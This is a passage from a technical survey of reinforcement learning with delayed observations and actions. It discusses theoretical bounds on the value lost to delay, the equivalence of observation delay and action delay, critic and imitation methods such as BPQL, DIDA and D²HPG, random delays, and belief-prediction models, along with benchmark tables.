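The left part is the average reward if the agent could learn the state before choosing an action. The right part is the best average reward if it must choose one action for all the states it considers possible. For example, if two states are equally likely and each has a different correct action with a reward of 1, the left part is 1 and the right part is 0.5. The other term measures how differently the two best policies distribute their visits over augmented states. It can be as large as 2 per step when the reward per step is at most 1, so in many problems the bound will be too loose to be useful.

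The published proof has a gap. It treats the best policy as one that always takes the highest immediate reward. This is true at the last step of an episode, but earlier a good policy often gives up some reward to get more later. Replacing r with Q* fixes the argument, where Q*(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally with full information. Consider a delayed policy that always picks the action with the highest average Q* under its belief. By a standard identity, known as the performance difference lemma, its total shortfall from the undelayed optimum is exactly the sum over steps of

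E_b[max_a Q*(s,a)] − max_a E_b[Q*(s,a)],

averaged over the situations the policy meets. The best delayed policy does at least as well, so this sum is an upper limit on the lost value, and the term for visits is no longer necessary. On the noisy line the formula gives a loss of d·v per step, the same as the direct calculation.

When the system is deterministic and the agent knows where it started, the belief puts all its weight on one state, both averages are equal, and the loss is zero. Another result of Chen and colleagues illustrates why the agent needs to know the starting state. They construct a system with two states and two actions that starts in either state with equal probability and stays there until step d+1. Only at that step can the agent earn a reward, which is 1 if it picks the action that matches the state. With a delay of d, the agent learns the starting state just in time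 and always earns 1, but with a delay of d+1 it learns the state one step too late, so it can only guess and its expected reward is 0.5.

The expected loss is therefore exactly half the total reward in every episode, however many episodes the agent has had to learn. Chen and colleagues state this as a lower bound on the average loss over K episodes, with a margin subtracted for lucky guesses. At 95 percent confidence, the average loss is at least 0.38 after 100 episodes and 0.49 after 10,000. The bound rises only because luck averages out over more episodes.

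Delay has such an abrupt effect here because the task has a deadline. On the noisy line, where every step matters equally, the loss grows steadily. In other systems it levels off. Suppose a system has two states and stays in the same one with probability p at each step, and the agent earns 1 for correctly predicting the next state. If the agent sees the present state and p = 0.9, it earns 0.9 per step on average. If it sees a state that is one step old, it earns p² + (1−p)² = 0.82, and if the state is ten steps old, it earns 0.54. Longer delays push this towards 0.5 but never below it, because the old state gives almost no information about the present one. Nath and colleagues get the same formula for a one-step delay in a version where the actions also move the system.

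In this example the loss is zero at p = 1, because the agent can predict everything, and at p = 0.5, because even the present state doesn't help predict the next one. The one-step loss is largest at p = 0.75. An uncertain belief therefore doesn't always mean a large loss from delay, because the loss depends on how much better the agent would act if it knew the state.

### The twenty-state experiment

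Chen and colleagues also measured the lost value in a small simulation with 20 states in a row, 5 actions and episodes of 10 steps. The agent earns 1 for each step it spends in either of the two middle states. One action moves the agent towards the middle, and the other four move it away. Each action works as intended with probability 0.99 in the nearly deterministic version and 0.8 in the noisier version. The table shows the reported loss per episode under constant delay, out of a maximum return of 10.

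| System | D = 1 | D = 2 | D = 3 | D = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly deterministic | 0.002 | 0.136 | 0.208 | 0.212 |
| Noisier | 0.007 | 0.178 | 0.323 | 0.328 |

The loss was larger in the noisier system and grew with delay, as the theory predicts. With random delays, the noisier system again had the larger loss, except at the shortest average delay, where the two systems tied.

The paper uses D inconsistently here. Under its formal definition, D = 1 means no delay, which fits the near-zero values in that column. However, in the description of the experiment, each run starts at step 1−D, which for D = 1 is one step before the episode and suggests a delay of one step. The loss of 0.007 is also more than four standard deviations from zero, although it should be exactly zero without delay. No delay is still the more likely meaning, because the loss increases by a factor of 25 or more between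 D = 1 and D = 2. In that case, the last column shows a delay of three steps.

A more serious problem is that the loss should be zero in every column. Under the published transition probabilities, the same action is best in all 20 states, and from either middle state it moves the agent to the other, which also gives a reward. An agent that always takes this action needs no measurements, so delay cannot hurt it. The reported losses must come from something else, perhaps how the runs start. Each run begins with random actions, four out of five of which push the agent away from the middle, so any difference between the two policies' starting positions would look like a loss from delay. The table is therefore poor evidence for the theory, even though its pattern agrees with it.

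This objection does not apply to the regret curves from the same simulation, which also rise with delay, because a learner does not know in advance which action is the good one and has to find out from late data. But each curve averages only three runs.

### When only the total delay matters

The results so far assume observation delay. Lee and colleagues' claim, reported earlier, that only the total delay matters for choosing actions would extend them to slow computation and slow motors. The claim holds for constant delays because the agent has the same information under either kind of delay when it chooses the action that takes effect at step t. Under an observation delay of k steps, it chooses that action at step t, when its newest measurement is from step t−k. Under an action delay of k steps, it has to choose the action at step t−k, when its newest measurement is also from step t−k.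 In both cases it remembers every action that takes effect before step t. Any policy for one kind of delay therefore also works for the other.

Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026), in *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turn this argument into a theorem for teams of agents. Each agent may have its own constant observation delay, action delay, or both, and may see only part of the environment. They prove that the two kinds of delay produce the same probabilities for everything that happens, and that an agent's observation and action delays add up. The older proof by Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht covers a single agent that runs forever and receives its costs no earlier than its observations. The new theorem holds for episodes of any length and any rule for adding up rewards.

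The theorem requires that delayed actions take effect in the order the agent chose them, that no agent can see another's pending actions, and that each agent bases its choices on its whole record of observations and actions. The shorter augmented state is enough only if the agents do not affect each other's movements, because an agent does not know what its teammates have done since its last measurement.

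The remaining condition concerns the start of an episode and is the hardest to meet. An agent with delayed observations can act blindly from the first step, while a machine with delayed actions normally does nothing until its first command gets through. To make the two cases equivalent, the theorem assumes that the waiting period is filled with actions the agent chose in advance. Without them, the action-delayed agent is strictly worse off. Sintes and colleagues show the difference on a 7 × 7 grid where two agents move to their targets and lose 1 point per step. With a three-step delay for one agent, the final average return was −1 under observation delay and −4 under action delay with an idle start, because the agent lost 3 points while waiting.

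Two delayed problems with the same best policy can differ in how hard they are to learn. Under action delay, an action chosen now produces its reward k steps later, so an algorithm that pairs each reward with the action chosen at the same step credits the wrong action. Sintes and colleagues show that action delay amounts to observation delay plus a reward delay of k steps. Holding each record until its matching reward arrives fixes the problem for Q-learning, an off-policy method that learns the value of each action in each state. The fix is imperfect for on-policy methods because the policy has changed by the time the reward arrives.

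Sintes and colleagues also tested the augmented state in settings where its guarantee does not hold. When agents on a 6 × 6 grid could block each other, learning under action delay found a better joint policy than learning under observation delay, though the reverse might happen on a different task. In a harder test, two simulated two-legged robots carried a package together. Policies trained with PPO under observation delay lost very little return when run under equal action delay. This suggests that designers could train in a simulator with delayed observations and then deploy on a machine with delayed actions, though the evidence so far comes from one task.

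### Random delays

All of this depends on the delay being constant. When delays are random, late observations and late actions are no longer interchangeable, because the agent can read the age of a measurement from its timestamp but cannot know the delay of an action in advance. In a one-dimensional system without noise, where errors grow by 10 percent per step, a random observation delay does no harm because the agent can calculate the present error from the old one and its pending actions. A random action delay does cause harm, since a correction of the right size for step 10 covers only three quarters of the error if it takes effect at step 13. Commands may also take effect out of order, which violates the ordering condition in the theorem of Sintes and colleagues.

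When random observation delay is the only complication and each measurement is a full state, the problem can still be given an augmented state, made up of the newest state received and the actions taken since. The length of this augmented state varies with the delay. It is not enough when observations are partial. Karamzade and colleagues note that a POMDP with constant delay converts into an undelayed POMDP with the same kind of observations. Under random delay, measurements that arrive out of sequence still matter, so the converted problem must treat all the measurements that arrive in a step, with their timestamps and delays, as one observation.

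Lee and colleagues propose making random delays constant by waiting. If no delay exceeds a known maximum, the agent can hold each measurement until it reaches that age before using it. Everything that applies to constant delay then applies, and the agent does not need to know how late each measurement was. In their simulations, an agent that did this performed almost exactly as well as one with a constant delay equal to the maximum.

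If the agent waits for the maximum delay, it always acts on the oldest information the link could produce. When delays are independent and equally likely to be anything from 1 to 20 steps, the freshest state available is on average only about 5.3 steps old. On the noisy line, using that state gives an average variance of about 6.3v, while waiting for the maximum gives 21v. Waiting makes sense when the maximum is close to the typical delay, or when a method for constant delay is so much better than the alternatives that it makes up for the older data.

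## Training policies on the last observation and the actions since

Standard algorithms work badly at long delays when the policy network is given the augmented state, even though that state holds everything an agent needs to act as well as the delay allows. Lee, Kim and Han (2026), in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, gave SAC the augmented state on six MuJoCo tasks with a delay of 20 control steps. SAC earned between 1 and 35 percent of the returns it earned without delay. Since these tasks are deterministic, most of that loss comes from difficulty in learning rather than from missing information.

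The methods in this section mostly keep the last observation and the actions since as the policy's input, and change how the policy learns. Delayed measurements eventually arrive, so by the time the agent trains on a step, it usually has the state in which the action took effect. An early method, dSARSA (2010), used this to correct records that paired states with the wrong actions. As Liotet, Maran and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation*, dSARSA credits a reward to the last observed state and the oldest pending action, which the machine carried out in that state, whereas an ordinary learner pairs that state with the newest action.

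### Giving the critic the state that arrived late

An actor-critic method needs its critic only during training, so the critic can use information that the policy won't have when it acts. Wang and colleagues applied this idea to SAC by realigning the stored data so that each action is paired with the state in which it took effect. The critic learns from the true state, while the actor still receives the delayed input.

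On four MuJoCo tasks with constant delays of 4, 8 and 12 steps, unmodified SAC averaged 1.2 percent of its undelayed return. Giving the critic the recovered states raised the average to 50.8 percent, and giving the actor the pending actions as well raised it to 75.9 percent. When actor and critic both received the augmented state, the average was only 38.6 percent, so the critic's input accounts for about half of the best result. Processing the pending actions with a plain feed-forward network worked far better than using a recurrent network (27.8 percent) or a transformer (35.1 percent). At about the same time, Kim and colleagues divided the inputs the same way in a method called BPQL, which several later papers build on.

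However, a critic that receives only the true state lacks information it needs to predict the return, because the return depends on what the delayed policy does next, and that depends on the old reading the policy holds. Suppose a robot is upright. If the policy's reading also shows it upright, the next action will probably be fine, but if the reading shows it tipping, the policy may push it over. The critic assigns both situations the same value.

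López and Cruz therefore give the critic both readings. This is the modified SAC from the earlier section on failure, and they call it Hindsight Critics. Write o(t) = s(t−d) for the delayed observation. At the end of an episode, the program looks up s(t) as the observation that arrived d steps later, and moves the critic's estimate Q(o(t), s(t), a(t)) towards

r(t) + γ · [Q(o(t+1), s(t+1), a′) − α log π(a′ | o(t+1))],

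where a′ is an action that the delayed policy π chooses from o(t+1) alone. The term with α is SAC's bonus for varied actions. There are two critics, and the formula uses the lower of their two estimates to guard against optimism. The actor then learns to choose, from o(t), actions that score highly on the critics' estimate for the true state. Afterwards the program discards the critics, and the policy that runs on the machine has exactly the same input as before.

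On Pendulum, the rise in AUC (the DelayBench score across delays of 0 to 16 steps) from 0.18 to 0.63 is roughly the difference between tolerating 3 steps of delay and tolerating 10. Against five standard algorithms, hindsight critics scored highest on 4 of 8 tasks, although on two of them, Swimmer and the double pendulum, the margin was below 0.01. At a delay of 16 steps the method also struggles to learn satisfactory behaviour. López and Cruz then added the pending actions to the input:

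| Task | SAC | SAC with pending actions | Hindsight critics | Hindsight critics with pending actions | PPO with pending actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.182 | 0.813 | 0.634 | 0.859 | 0.243 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.219 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 0.037 | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.036 |
| Reacher | 0.509 | 0.862 | 0.490 | 0.875 | 0.757 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.034 | 0.187 | 0.237 | 0.406 | 0.128 |
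| Hopper | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.121 |
| Walker2d | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.017 | 0.159 |
| Swimmer | 0.198 | 0.233 | 0.322 | 0.341 | 0.309 |

With pending actions, hindsight critics score highest on five tasks and PPO on the other three. The table only loosely supports López and Cruz's conclusion that hindsight critics alone help SAC about as much as pending actions do. Pending actions help far more on Reacher and clearly more on Pendulum, while hindsight critics help more on HalfCheetah and Swimmer.

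There is reason to expect the combination to do better than either part. With a delay of one step, the critic needs only o(t) and s(t), because the policy's next input is s(t). With a delay of five steps, the critic lacks the policy's next four inputs, which are the states between o(t) and s(t). In a deterministic system, it can infer them from o(t) and the pending actions.

The scores near zero on the inverted pendulum and Hopper are harder to explain because they conflict with other results. Lee and colleagues also trained SAC on the last state and the pending actions, and it earned 936 out of 1000 on the inverted pendulum at a delay of 5 steps and 932 at 10. On Hopper at 5 steps, it reached 92 percent of the undelayed return. The two papers use different versions of these tasks and possibly different training lengths. Pending actions can evidently work for balancing, so something in the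 DelayBench training setup probably lowers SAC's scores on these tasks.

### How much delay the critic should assume

A critic that receives the present state learns quickly, while one that receives the full augmented state is accurate but slow to train. As a compromise, Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Strongly Delayed Feedback Through Auxiliary Short Delays*, train the critic for a shorter delay than the real one. For a real delay of 10 steps, they might use an auxiliary delay of 5, so the critic's input is the state from five steps ago and the last five actions. The agent can assemble this input for any past step because the state has arrived by the time the critic is trained.

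When there is a finite set of actions, the method keeps two value estimates, Q for the long delay and Q′ for the short one. It moves Q towards

r + γ · Q′(I′(t+1), a*),

where I′ is the augmented state for the short delay and a* is the action that Q rates highest in the long-delay augmented state at step t+1. The long-delay estimate picks the action and the short-delay estimate supplies its value. For continuous actions, the policy takes the long augmented state as input and learns directly from the short-delay critic.

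The saving comes from giving the critic fewer augmented states to learn. In the earlier example with 20 states and 5 actions, shortening the delay from 10 steps to 5 cuts the number of augmented states from about 195 million to 62,500. Wu and colleagues state that learning becomes more efficient by a factor of Aᵏ, where k is the number of steps by which the auxiliary delay is shorter. The bound they cite does not give that factor directly, because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of augmented states, and in this example it falls by a factor of less than two. The factor of Aᵏ follows only if the bound counts complete passes over all augmented states rather than single samples.

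An auxiliary delay of zero makes the critic's problem smallest and does no harm in a deterministic system, but in a noisy one it can mislead the agent. Suppose an agent can take a short route over a slippery bridge or a longer route on flat ground. With up-to-date information it could correct every slip, so an undelayed critic assigns the bridge a high value. If its information is ten steps old, the agent falls off before it learns that it slipped. A critic trained for a delay of five steps at least accounts for slips being noticed late. In a noisy toy problem with a delay of 10, Wu and colleagues found that an auxiliary delay of 5 beat ordinary Q-learning on the augmented state, while an auxiliary delay of 0 did worse than it.

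Wu and colleagues classify BPQL as the case with zero auxiliary delay. Its critic is less optimistic than the one in the bridge example because it learns from what the delayed policy actually does, including the falls. However, it still cannot distinguish moments when the policy is well informed from moments when it is not. They found that the best auxiliary delay varied irregularly between tasks, so a designer has to search for it. The method also assumes that the real delay is constant and known.

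### Copying a policy that knows the present state

Another way to shorten the learning is to train a policy without delay first and then teach a delayed policy to imitate it. Liotet, Maran and colleagues call their version DIDA. An expert first learns with ordinary SAC in an environment without delay, normally a simulator. The delayed policy then runs in the same simulator but receives only the augmented state, which consists of the state from d steps ago and the actions since. At every step the expert, which receives the present state, supplies the action it would have chosen, and the delayed policy learns to choose that action from the augmented state. Except in the first round, the data come from the delayed policy's own runs, so that it can learn to recover when its mistakes take it to states the expert would never visit.

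The resulting policy chooses each action with the expert's probability, averaged over the belief. That is generally not the best delayed policy, since the expert in the example above would cross the bridge. Liotet and colleagues bound the cost. The shortfall from the expert's value is at most

2 · L_Q · L_π · σ / (1 − γ),

where σ is the typical spread of the belief, L_π measures how sharply the expert's action changes with the state, and L_Q how sharply the expected return changes with the action. The bound is zero in a deterministic system. They also construct problems in which every delayed policy falls short of the best undelayed policy by at least 40 percent of this amount. In the worst case, then, the limit comes mostly from the delay and hardly from the imitation. The formula also suggests copying an expert whose actions change smoothly with the state, even if it is slightly worse.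 Liotet and colleagues chose SAC partly for that reason.

At a delay of 5 steps, DIDA came close to its final performance within half a million steps on the MuJoCo tasks, counting the expert's training. It learned faster than every method in the comparison, except SAC with the augmented state on Pendulum. On HalfCheetah and Reacher, it finished far below the expert. Liotet and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the random actions that fill the waiting period at the start, because these actions leave the simulated cheetah on its head. DIDA also handles fractional delays. In a currency-trading task with one decision per minute, the delayed policy stayed profitable when orders took effect 10 seconds late.

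Lee, Kim and Han explain when copying loses nothing. Two augmented states are belief-equivalent if they imply the same belief about the current state. Suppose an object on a line moves by the chosen amount plus some noise, with a delay of one step. If it was last seen at −0.2 and a move of +0.3 is pending, it is probably near 0.1. If it was last seen at 0.0 and a move of +0.1 is pending, it is also probably near 0.1, with the same uncertainty. The agent can therefore treat the two cases as one.

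In a deterministic system, merging all equivalent augmented states leaves at most as many states as the original problem had. In the same example with a delay of 4 steps, the 12,500 augmented states shrink to 20 or fewer. The merged problem is the undelayed problem, so the best delayed policy is to work out the present state and then apply the best undelayed policy.

This exactness doesn't hold for noisy systems, because two augmented states can imply the same belief and still differ in what the agent will learn next. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two states the system is in. If the toss happened just after the last measurement, the next measurement reveals the result, but if it happened one step ago, the agent has to wait for the whole delay. For noisy systems, Lee and colleagues merge states whose beliefs are nearly equal and bound the resulting loss, but the bound is very loose.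 With the usual discount of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a mismatch of 0.01 in the merged transition probabilities gives a bound of 99 on the loss, while the maximum return is 100.

Finding equivalent states among continuous positions and velocities takes a lot of data, so the recommended version skips it. The program, D²HPG, rebuilds undelayed records from its own delayed experience and trains an undelayed actor and critic on them. It then trains the delayed policy to match the mean and spread of the undelayed actor's actions. In effect, this is imitation without the undelayed simulator that DIDA requires. BPQL also updates the delayed policy directly. VDPO, from 2024, alternates between learning an undelayed policy and copying it. The table gives the returns at a delay of 20 steps.

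| Task | SAC, no delay | SAC with augmented state | VDPO | BPQL | D²HPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3279 | 697 | 2420 | 2070 | 2694 |
| HalfCheetah | 8608 | 111 | 2342 | 2861 | 4089 |
| Hopper | 2435 | 299 | 1360 | 1527 | 1819 |
| Walker2d | 3306 | 347 | 795 | 847 | 1152 |
| Humanoid | 3228 | 341 | 791 | 1198 | 1830 |
| Inverted pendulum | 964 | 341 | 19 | 568 | 637 |

D²HPG beats BPQL by 12 to 53 percent here, and since it contains BPQL, the imitation accounts for the difference. At 5 steps the two are nearly equal on HalfCheetah, and VDPO is ahead of both on Ant and Walker2d. These returns are averaged over all of training, with five random seeds, so they depend as much on learning speed as on the quality of the final policy. This is how VDPO could score 4373 on Ant with a 5-step delay, well above SAC with no delay. Twenty steps last 1 second in Ant and HalfCheetah and 0.16 seconds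 in Hopper and Walker2d.

Lee and colleagues added noise to the motors at a delay of 10 steps. With noise of up to 5 percent of the maximum action, D²HPG kept at least 90 percent of its noise-free return on all five tasks. At 10 percent, it kept between 65 and 84 percent, more than BPQL on two tasks and less on three. Neither method accounts for uncertainty about the present state, so the comparison does not show how much a critic with an intermediate delay would have helped.

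### When the delay varies

All the methods so far assume a constant delay, though Wang and colleagues also tested a varying one. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2020) introduced DCAC, an algorithm designed for random delays. Its input is the newest observation, the last K actions, and the measured observation and action delays, where K is the longest total delay the designer allows for.

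When DCAC learns from stored experience, it also replaces some of the old policy's actions with the current policy's. Suppose observations and rewards arrive three steps late. The measurements that reach the agent at steps 11, 12 and 13 describe steps 8, 9 and 10, so no action chosen at step 10 or later could have influenced them. DCAC can therefore replace the actions chosen at steps 10, 11 and 12, and the stored fragment remains a valid record of what would have happened. It then adds up three steps of real rewards before it relies on its critic. This multiplies the effect of the critic's errors by γ³, a reduction of only 3 percent at a discount of 0.99. The greater benefit is probably faster learning, because one update now reaches forward to the moment just before the action's consequences appear.

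With a constant total delay of 5 steps, DCAC clearly outperformed SAC with the same input. It also did best when Ramstedt and colleagues used delays they had recorded between a computer and a flying robot over Wi-Fi, with a control step of 20 ms, although every algorithm failed on Ant. DCAC performs poorly with longer delays. In their 2025 work on the conservative agent, Lee and colleagues scored it on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is SAC without delay. It averaged 0.63 when delays ranged up to 5 steps, 0.26 up to 10 and 0.03 up to 20. Its critic still has to learn values for the full augmented state, and the resampling does not reduce the number of those states. DCAC is also slow to train, and Liotet and colleagues left it out of their comparison because early runs took more than 50 times as long as DIDA.

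The conservative agent, described in the previous section, holds each measurement until it reaches the maximum age. In practice it is a sorted queue in front of a constant-delay method, and it requires a record of which step each measurement belongs to. Combined with BPQL, it averaged 0.91, 0.81 and 0.48 on the same scale for maximum delays of 5, 10 and 20 steps. Much of this performance comes from BPQL, since DCAC used fresher data and did worse.

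The comparison also has a rule that favours waiting. Lee and colleagues assume that an agent uses one new state per step, and only after it has used every earlier one, so an agent that falls behind can never catch up. If delays are equally likely to be anything from 1 to 20 steps, a delay of 20 turns up after about 20 measurements on average, and from then on every agent is 20 steps behind. An agent that waits therefore performs almost as well as others that have to follow the rule, but it can perform much worse than one that skips straight to the newest state.

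Waiting for the maximum delay loses the most performance when most delays are short. Suppose 95 percent of measurements arrive after 2 steps and the rest after 20. The newest available state is then about 2 steps old on average, and the best controller for the noisy object on a line leaves a variance of about 3v, where v is the variance of one disturbance. An agent that waits for the maximum acts as if every measurement took 20 steps, which leaves a variance of 21v. If errors grow by 10 percent per step, the two variances are about 4v and 256v.

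Lee and colleagues suggest a cutoff for long-tailed delays. The agent waits only up to, say, the 95th percentile of the delay, and if a state has not arrived by then, it reuses the previous one. Choosing the cutoff requires some knowledge of the delay distribution. Ramstedt and colleagues did something similar with their Wi-Fi data, in which the slowest messages took up to a second, or 50 control steps. Newer messages almost always overtook any that took longer than 80 ms, so they capped the recorded delays at 80 ms and saw no loss of performance.

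It is less certain whether an agent can learn to use the newest state. Wang and colleagues' method, which gives the critic the true state and the actor the pending actions, averaged 77.0 percent of SAC's undelayed return under varying delays of up to 4, 8 and 12 steps. It averaged about the same, 75.9 percent, under constant delays of those lengths, even though measurements were often fresher under the varying delays. The policy may not have been able to use the fresher measurements, since Wang and colleagues leave the use of timestamps to future work. When Lee and colleagues ran the same method on their own tasks, it averaged only 0.41, 0.25 and 0.14, so results from one paper are a poor guide to how a method will perform in another setup.

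### Choosing a method

An actor that receives the pending actions, trained with a critic that receives the recovered true state, is the natural starting point if the delay is constant and known. This setup is simple, and most of the stronger methods above include it. At delays of 10 steps or more, imitating an undelayed policy gives a useful further improvement. DIDA needs fewer resources when an undelayed simulator is available, while D²HPG can learn from delayed experience alone. On a noisy system, it is worth searching for an auxiliary delay between zero and the real delay.

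If the delay is constant but unknown, the designer should measure it. Ramstedt and colleagues describe a way to do this with a single clock. The machine tags each observation with the timestamp of the action it was then carrying out, and the agent subtracts that from the current time to get the total delay. Measuring the observation delay and action delay separately requires synchronised clocks.

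When delays are random and timestamps are reliable, holding every measurement until the maximum delay has passed works well if that maximum is close to the typical delay. If most measurements arrive much sooner than the slowest, it is better to give the policy the newest state, its age and the last K actions, and to set K by a cutoff instead of the longest delay ever seen.

Pending actions rarely make the input too large. At a delay of 20 steps, they enlarge Ant's input from 27 numbers to 187. For a network with two layers of 256 units, the multiplications per decision rise from about 77,000 to about 118,000, a negligible increase on most computers. At this size, López and Cruz's argument that policies with memory are inefficient for fast control applies only to very small processors. Pending actions add very little to an input of camera images. Wang and colleagues found that on tasks with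 large observations, a policy with pending actions lost only about 20 percent of its performance at a delay of 12 steps. Hindsight critics without pending actions make most sense when engineers cannot change the input of the deployed policy, and they work only if the delay stays constant.

None of these methods fits a machine whose action delays vary and are unknown until after the agent has acted. Wikman and colleagues built an algorithm for that case, Actor-Critic with Delay Adaptation, which puts an extra layer between the agent and the machine and relies on a learned model of the system.

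## Estimating the present state from old measurements

A designer can put a predictor in front of the policy instead of giving it the last observation and the pending actions. The predictor starts from the last observed state, estimates where the pending actions have taken the system, and passes that estimate to the policy, which acts as if there were no delay. The policy's input then stays the same size at any delay. However, the agent needs a model of the system, which it usually has to learn, and the policy acts on any errors the model makes.

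### Rolling a model forward

For a state s and an action a, a model gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each possible next state s′. With d pending actions, the agent applies the model d times. It starts from s(t−d) and uses a(t−d) to get a distribution over s(t−d+1), then uses the next action to get a distribution over s(t−d+2), and so on up to the present. The result is the belief:

b(s(t)) = Σ P(s(t−d+1) | s(t−d), a(t−d)) · … · P(s(t) | s(t−1), a(t−1)),

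where the sum runs over all possible states in between. For the noisy object on a line, the belief is centred on the last observed position plus the pending moves, with a variance of d·v, and the centre is all the controller needs. In most other systems a single predicted state loses information that the policy needs.

### When the future branches

Suppose a robot is driving towards a person who was straight ahead in its last image, taken five steps ago. The person has since stepped left or right with equal probability, leaving enough room for the robot to pass through the middle. The average of the two possible positions is still straight ahead. A policy that receives only this average steers left or right to avoid it, and runs into the person half the time. A policy that receives the whole belief accounts for both positions and drives straight on.

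Acting on only the most likely position can be unsafe. If people step left 60 percent of the time, a policy that receives "left" may steer right and hit the person the other 40 percent of the time. The drone in *Localization Is Sufficient for GPS-Denied Aerial Navigation* (2026) faces the same problem when estimating its own position. It uses a weighted median that stays at or near one of the peaks of its belief, and checks whether the belief has several peaks. If several peaks persist over multiple observations, the drone flies a manoeuvre chosen to distinguish between the possible positions.

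A particle filter can track several possibilities at once because it represents the belief as a set of sampled states, called particles. Each particle moves according to the model, and when a measurement arrives, the filter gives more weight to the particles that fit it. Most versions then resample, copying the heavy particles and dropping the light ones. *EviTrack* (2026) points out that resampling can drop the correct possibility before the evidence for it arrives. Without resampling, a few particles end up with nearly all the weight.

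Liotet instead trains a network to compress the whole belief into a fixed-length vector, which the policy takes as input. This gave satisfactory results in both deterministic and noisy environments. Liotet also shows that in some environments, model-based approaches do worse than the best delayed policy. The coin toss from the previous section suggests why. Suppose the agent earns 1 for guessing the result correctly and loses 0.2 for each step it waits. Guessing now earns 0.5 on average, while waiting earns 0.8 if the result arrives at the next step and nothing if it arrives in five steps. The belief is 50:50 in both cases, so a policy that receives only the belief over the present state has to act the same way in both.

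### Errors that grow with the delay

A learned model is slightly wrong at every step, and rolling it forward feeds each error into the next prediction. Suppose one application of the model is off by at most ε, and the system stretches the distance between two nearby states by at most a factor L per step. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) uses a bound on the error after d steps that amounts to

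ε · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(d−1)).

With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.1, the bound is 0.16 after 10 steps and 0.57 after 20. The bound grows exponentially, as the paper describes, only if L is above 1, which is the case for a robot that has to balance. With L = 1 the bound grows in proportion to the delay, and with L = 0.9 it never exceeds 0.1.

One approach avoids predicting the present state. *Belief Projection-Based Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced BPQL, partly because model errors grow quickly in noisy systems with long delays. BPQL approximates the value of an augmented state by taking a value function defined on ordinary states and averaging it over the belief. The agent never has to compute the belief, because each true state that arrives late is a random draw from it, and training on many stored records averages over these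 draws.

*Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Observations via World Models* (Karamzade, Kalsi and colleagues, 2024) applies prediction to camera images under constant delay. It builds on Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a world model and trains its policy on runs simulated by that model. Dreamer compresses everything observed so far into a latent state, a vector that stands in for the system's state. The world model trains on records realigned to remove the delay. The policy then receives either the old latent state with the pending actions, or a latent state that the model has rolled forward to the present. The better variants beat a Dreamer not adapted for delay by up to 250 percent.

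*Directly Forecasting Belief* replaces the repeated model steps with a transformer called DFBT, which predicts all the missing states at once, so its errors do not feed into one another. The theory does not prove that DFBT is more accurate, because it assumes a limit on the error of the direct prediction, and that limit may rise with the delay. The evidence for DFBT is experimental. The table gives returns at constant delays of 8, 32 and 128 steps, where 0 is a random policy and 1 is SAC without delay. The recursive model is the 2024 Dreamer method.

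| Task | Recursive world model | BPQL | DFBT with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.08 / 0.08 / 0.15 | 0.40 / 0.40 / 0.08 | 0.35 / 0.42 / 0.41 |
| Hopper | 0.11 / 0.11 / 0.09 | 0.87 / 0.89 / 0.08 | 0.77 / 0.68 / 0.20 |
| Walker2d | 0.11 / 0.08 / 0.08 | 1.07 / 0.37 / 0.07 | 0.99 / 0.64 / 0.40 |

BPQL scores higher at a delay of 8 steps and DFBT at 128. HalfCheetah runs about as well on readings 6.4 seconds old as on readings 0.4 seconds old, which is possible because its physics is deterministic. DFBT also benefits from having the reward of every step up to the last one in its input, since the reward in these tasks largely measures forward speed. This requires rewards to arrive on time. Its prediction model also benefits from training on a large set of undelayed recordings. When the agent had to learn the belief model from scratch during training, its score at a delay of 32 steps fell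 to about 0.1 on all three tasks.

Direct prediction also takes about 4 ms at any delay. The recursive world model took 1.9 ms for a delay of 8 steps but 26.5 ms for 128. At 50 actions a second, a control step lasts 20 ms, so the 128-step prediction would add to the delay it is meant to compensate for.

A belief model trained on recordings may be inaccurate in the situations that a new policy creates. Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization*, argue that freezing the model before training the policy is risky because the model then has to extrapolate to unfamiliar states and its errors accumulate. Their method trains the belief model and the policy together, using only undelayed recordings, and keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. DFBT's results partly support the argument. Continuing to train its belief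 model alongside the policy raised the score at 32 steps from 0.68 to 0.84 on Hopper and from 0.64 to 0.96 on Walker2d, but made little difference on HalfCheetah.

### Measurements that arrive out of order

All these predictors start from one old state and roll forward. If delays are random and each measurement shows only part of the state, the agent may hold a newer measurement while an older one is still on its way. Karamzade and colleagues handle this case in their work on random observation delays, which they presented at a conference in June 2026. Their agent, also built on Dreamer, keeps a buffer of observations, each stamped with the step at which the sensor took it. At every step, the agent does the following:

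1. It adds any new arrivals to the buffer.
2. It finds the latest step up to which no observation is missing and takes the latent state for that step.
3. It moves forward to the present one step at a time. If the buffer holds the observation from a step, a network updates the latent state with the previous action and that observation. If it does not, the world model predicts the latent state from the previous action alone.
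4. It passes the final latent state to the policy.

Suppose it is step 6, and the agent has received observations 1, 2, 3 and 5. The record is complete up to step 3, so the agent starts from its latent state at step 3. It uses the model to predict the state at step 4 from action 3, updates to step 5 using action 4 and observation 5, and then predicts step 6 from action 5. The policy now chooses action 6. If observation 4 arrives at step 7, the agent goes back to step 3 and recomputes steps 4 and 5 using observations 4 and 5. From then on, it can start from step 5.

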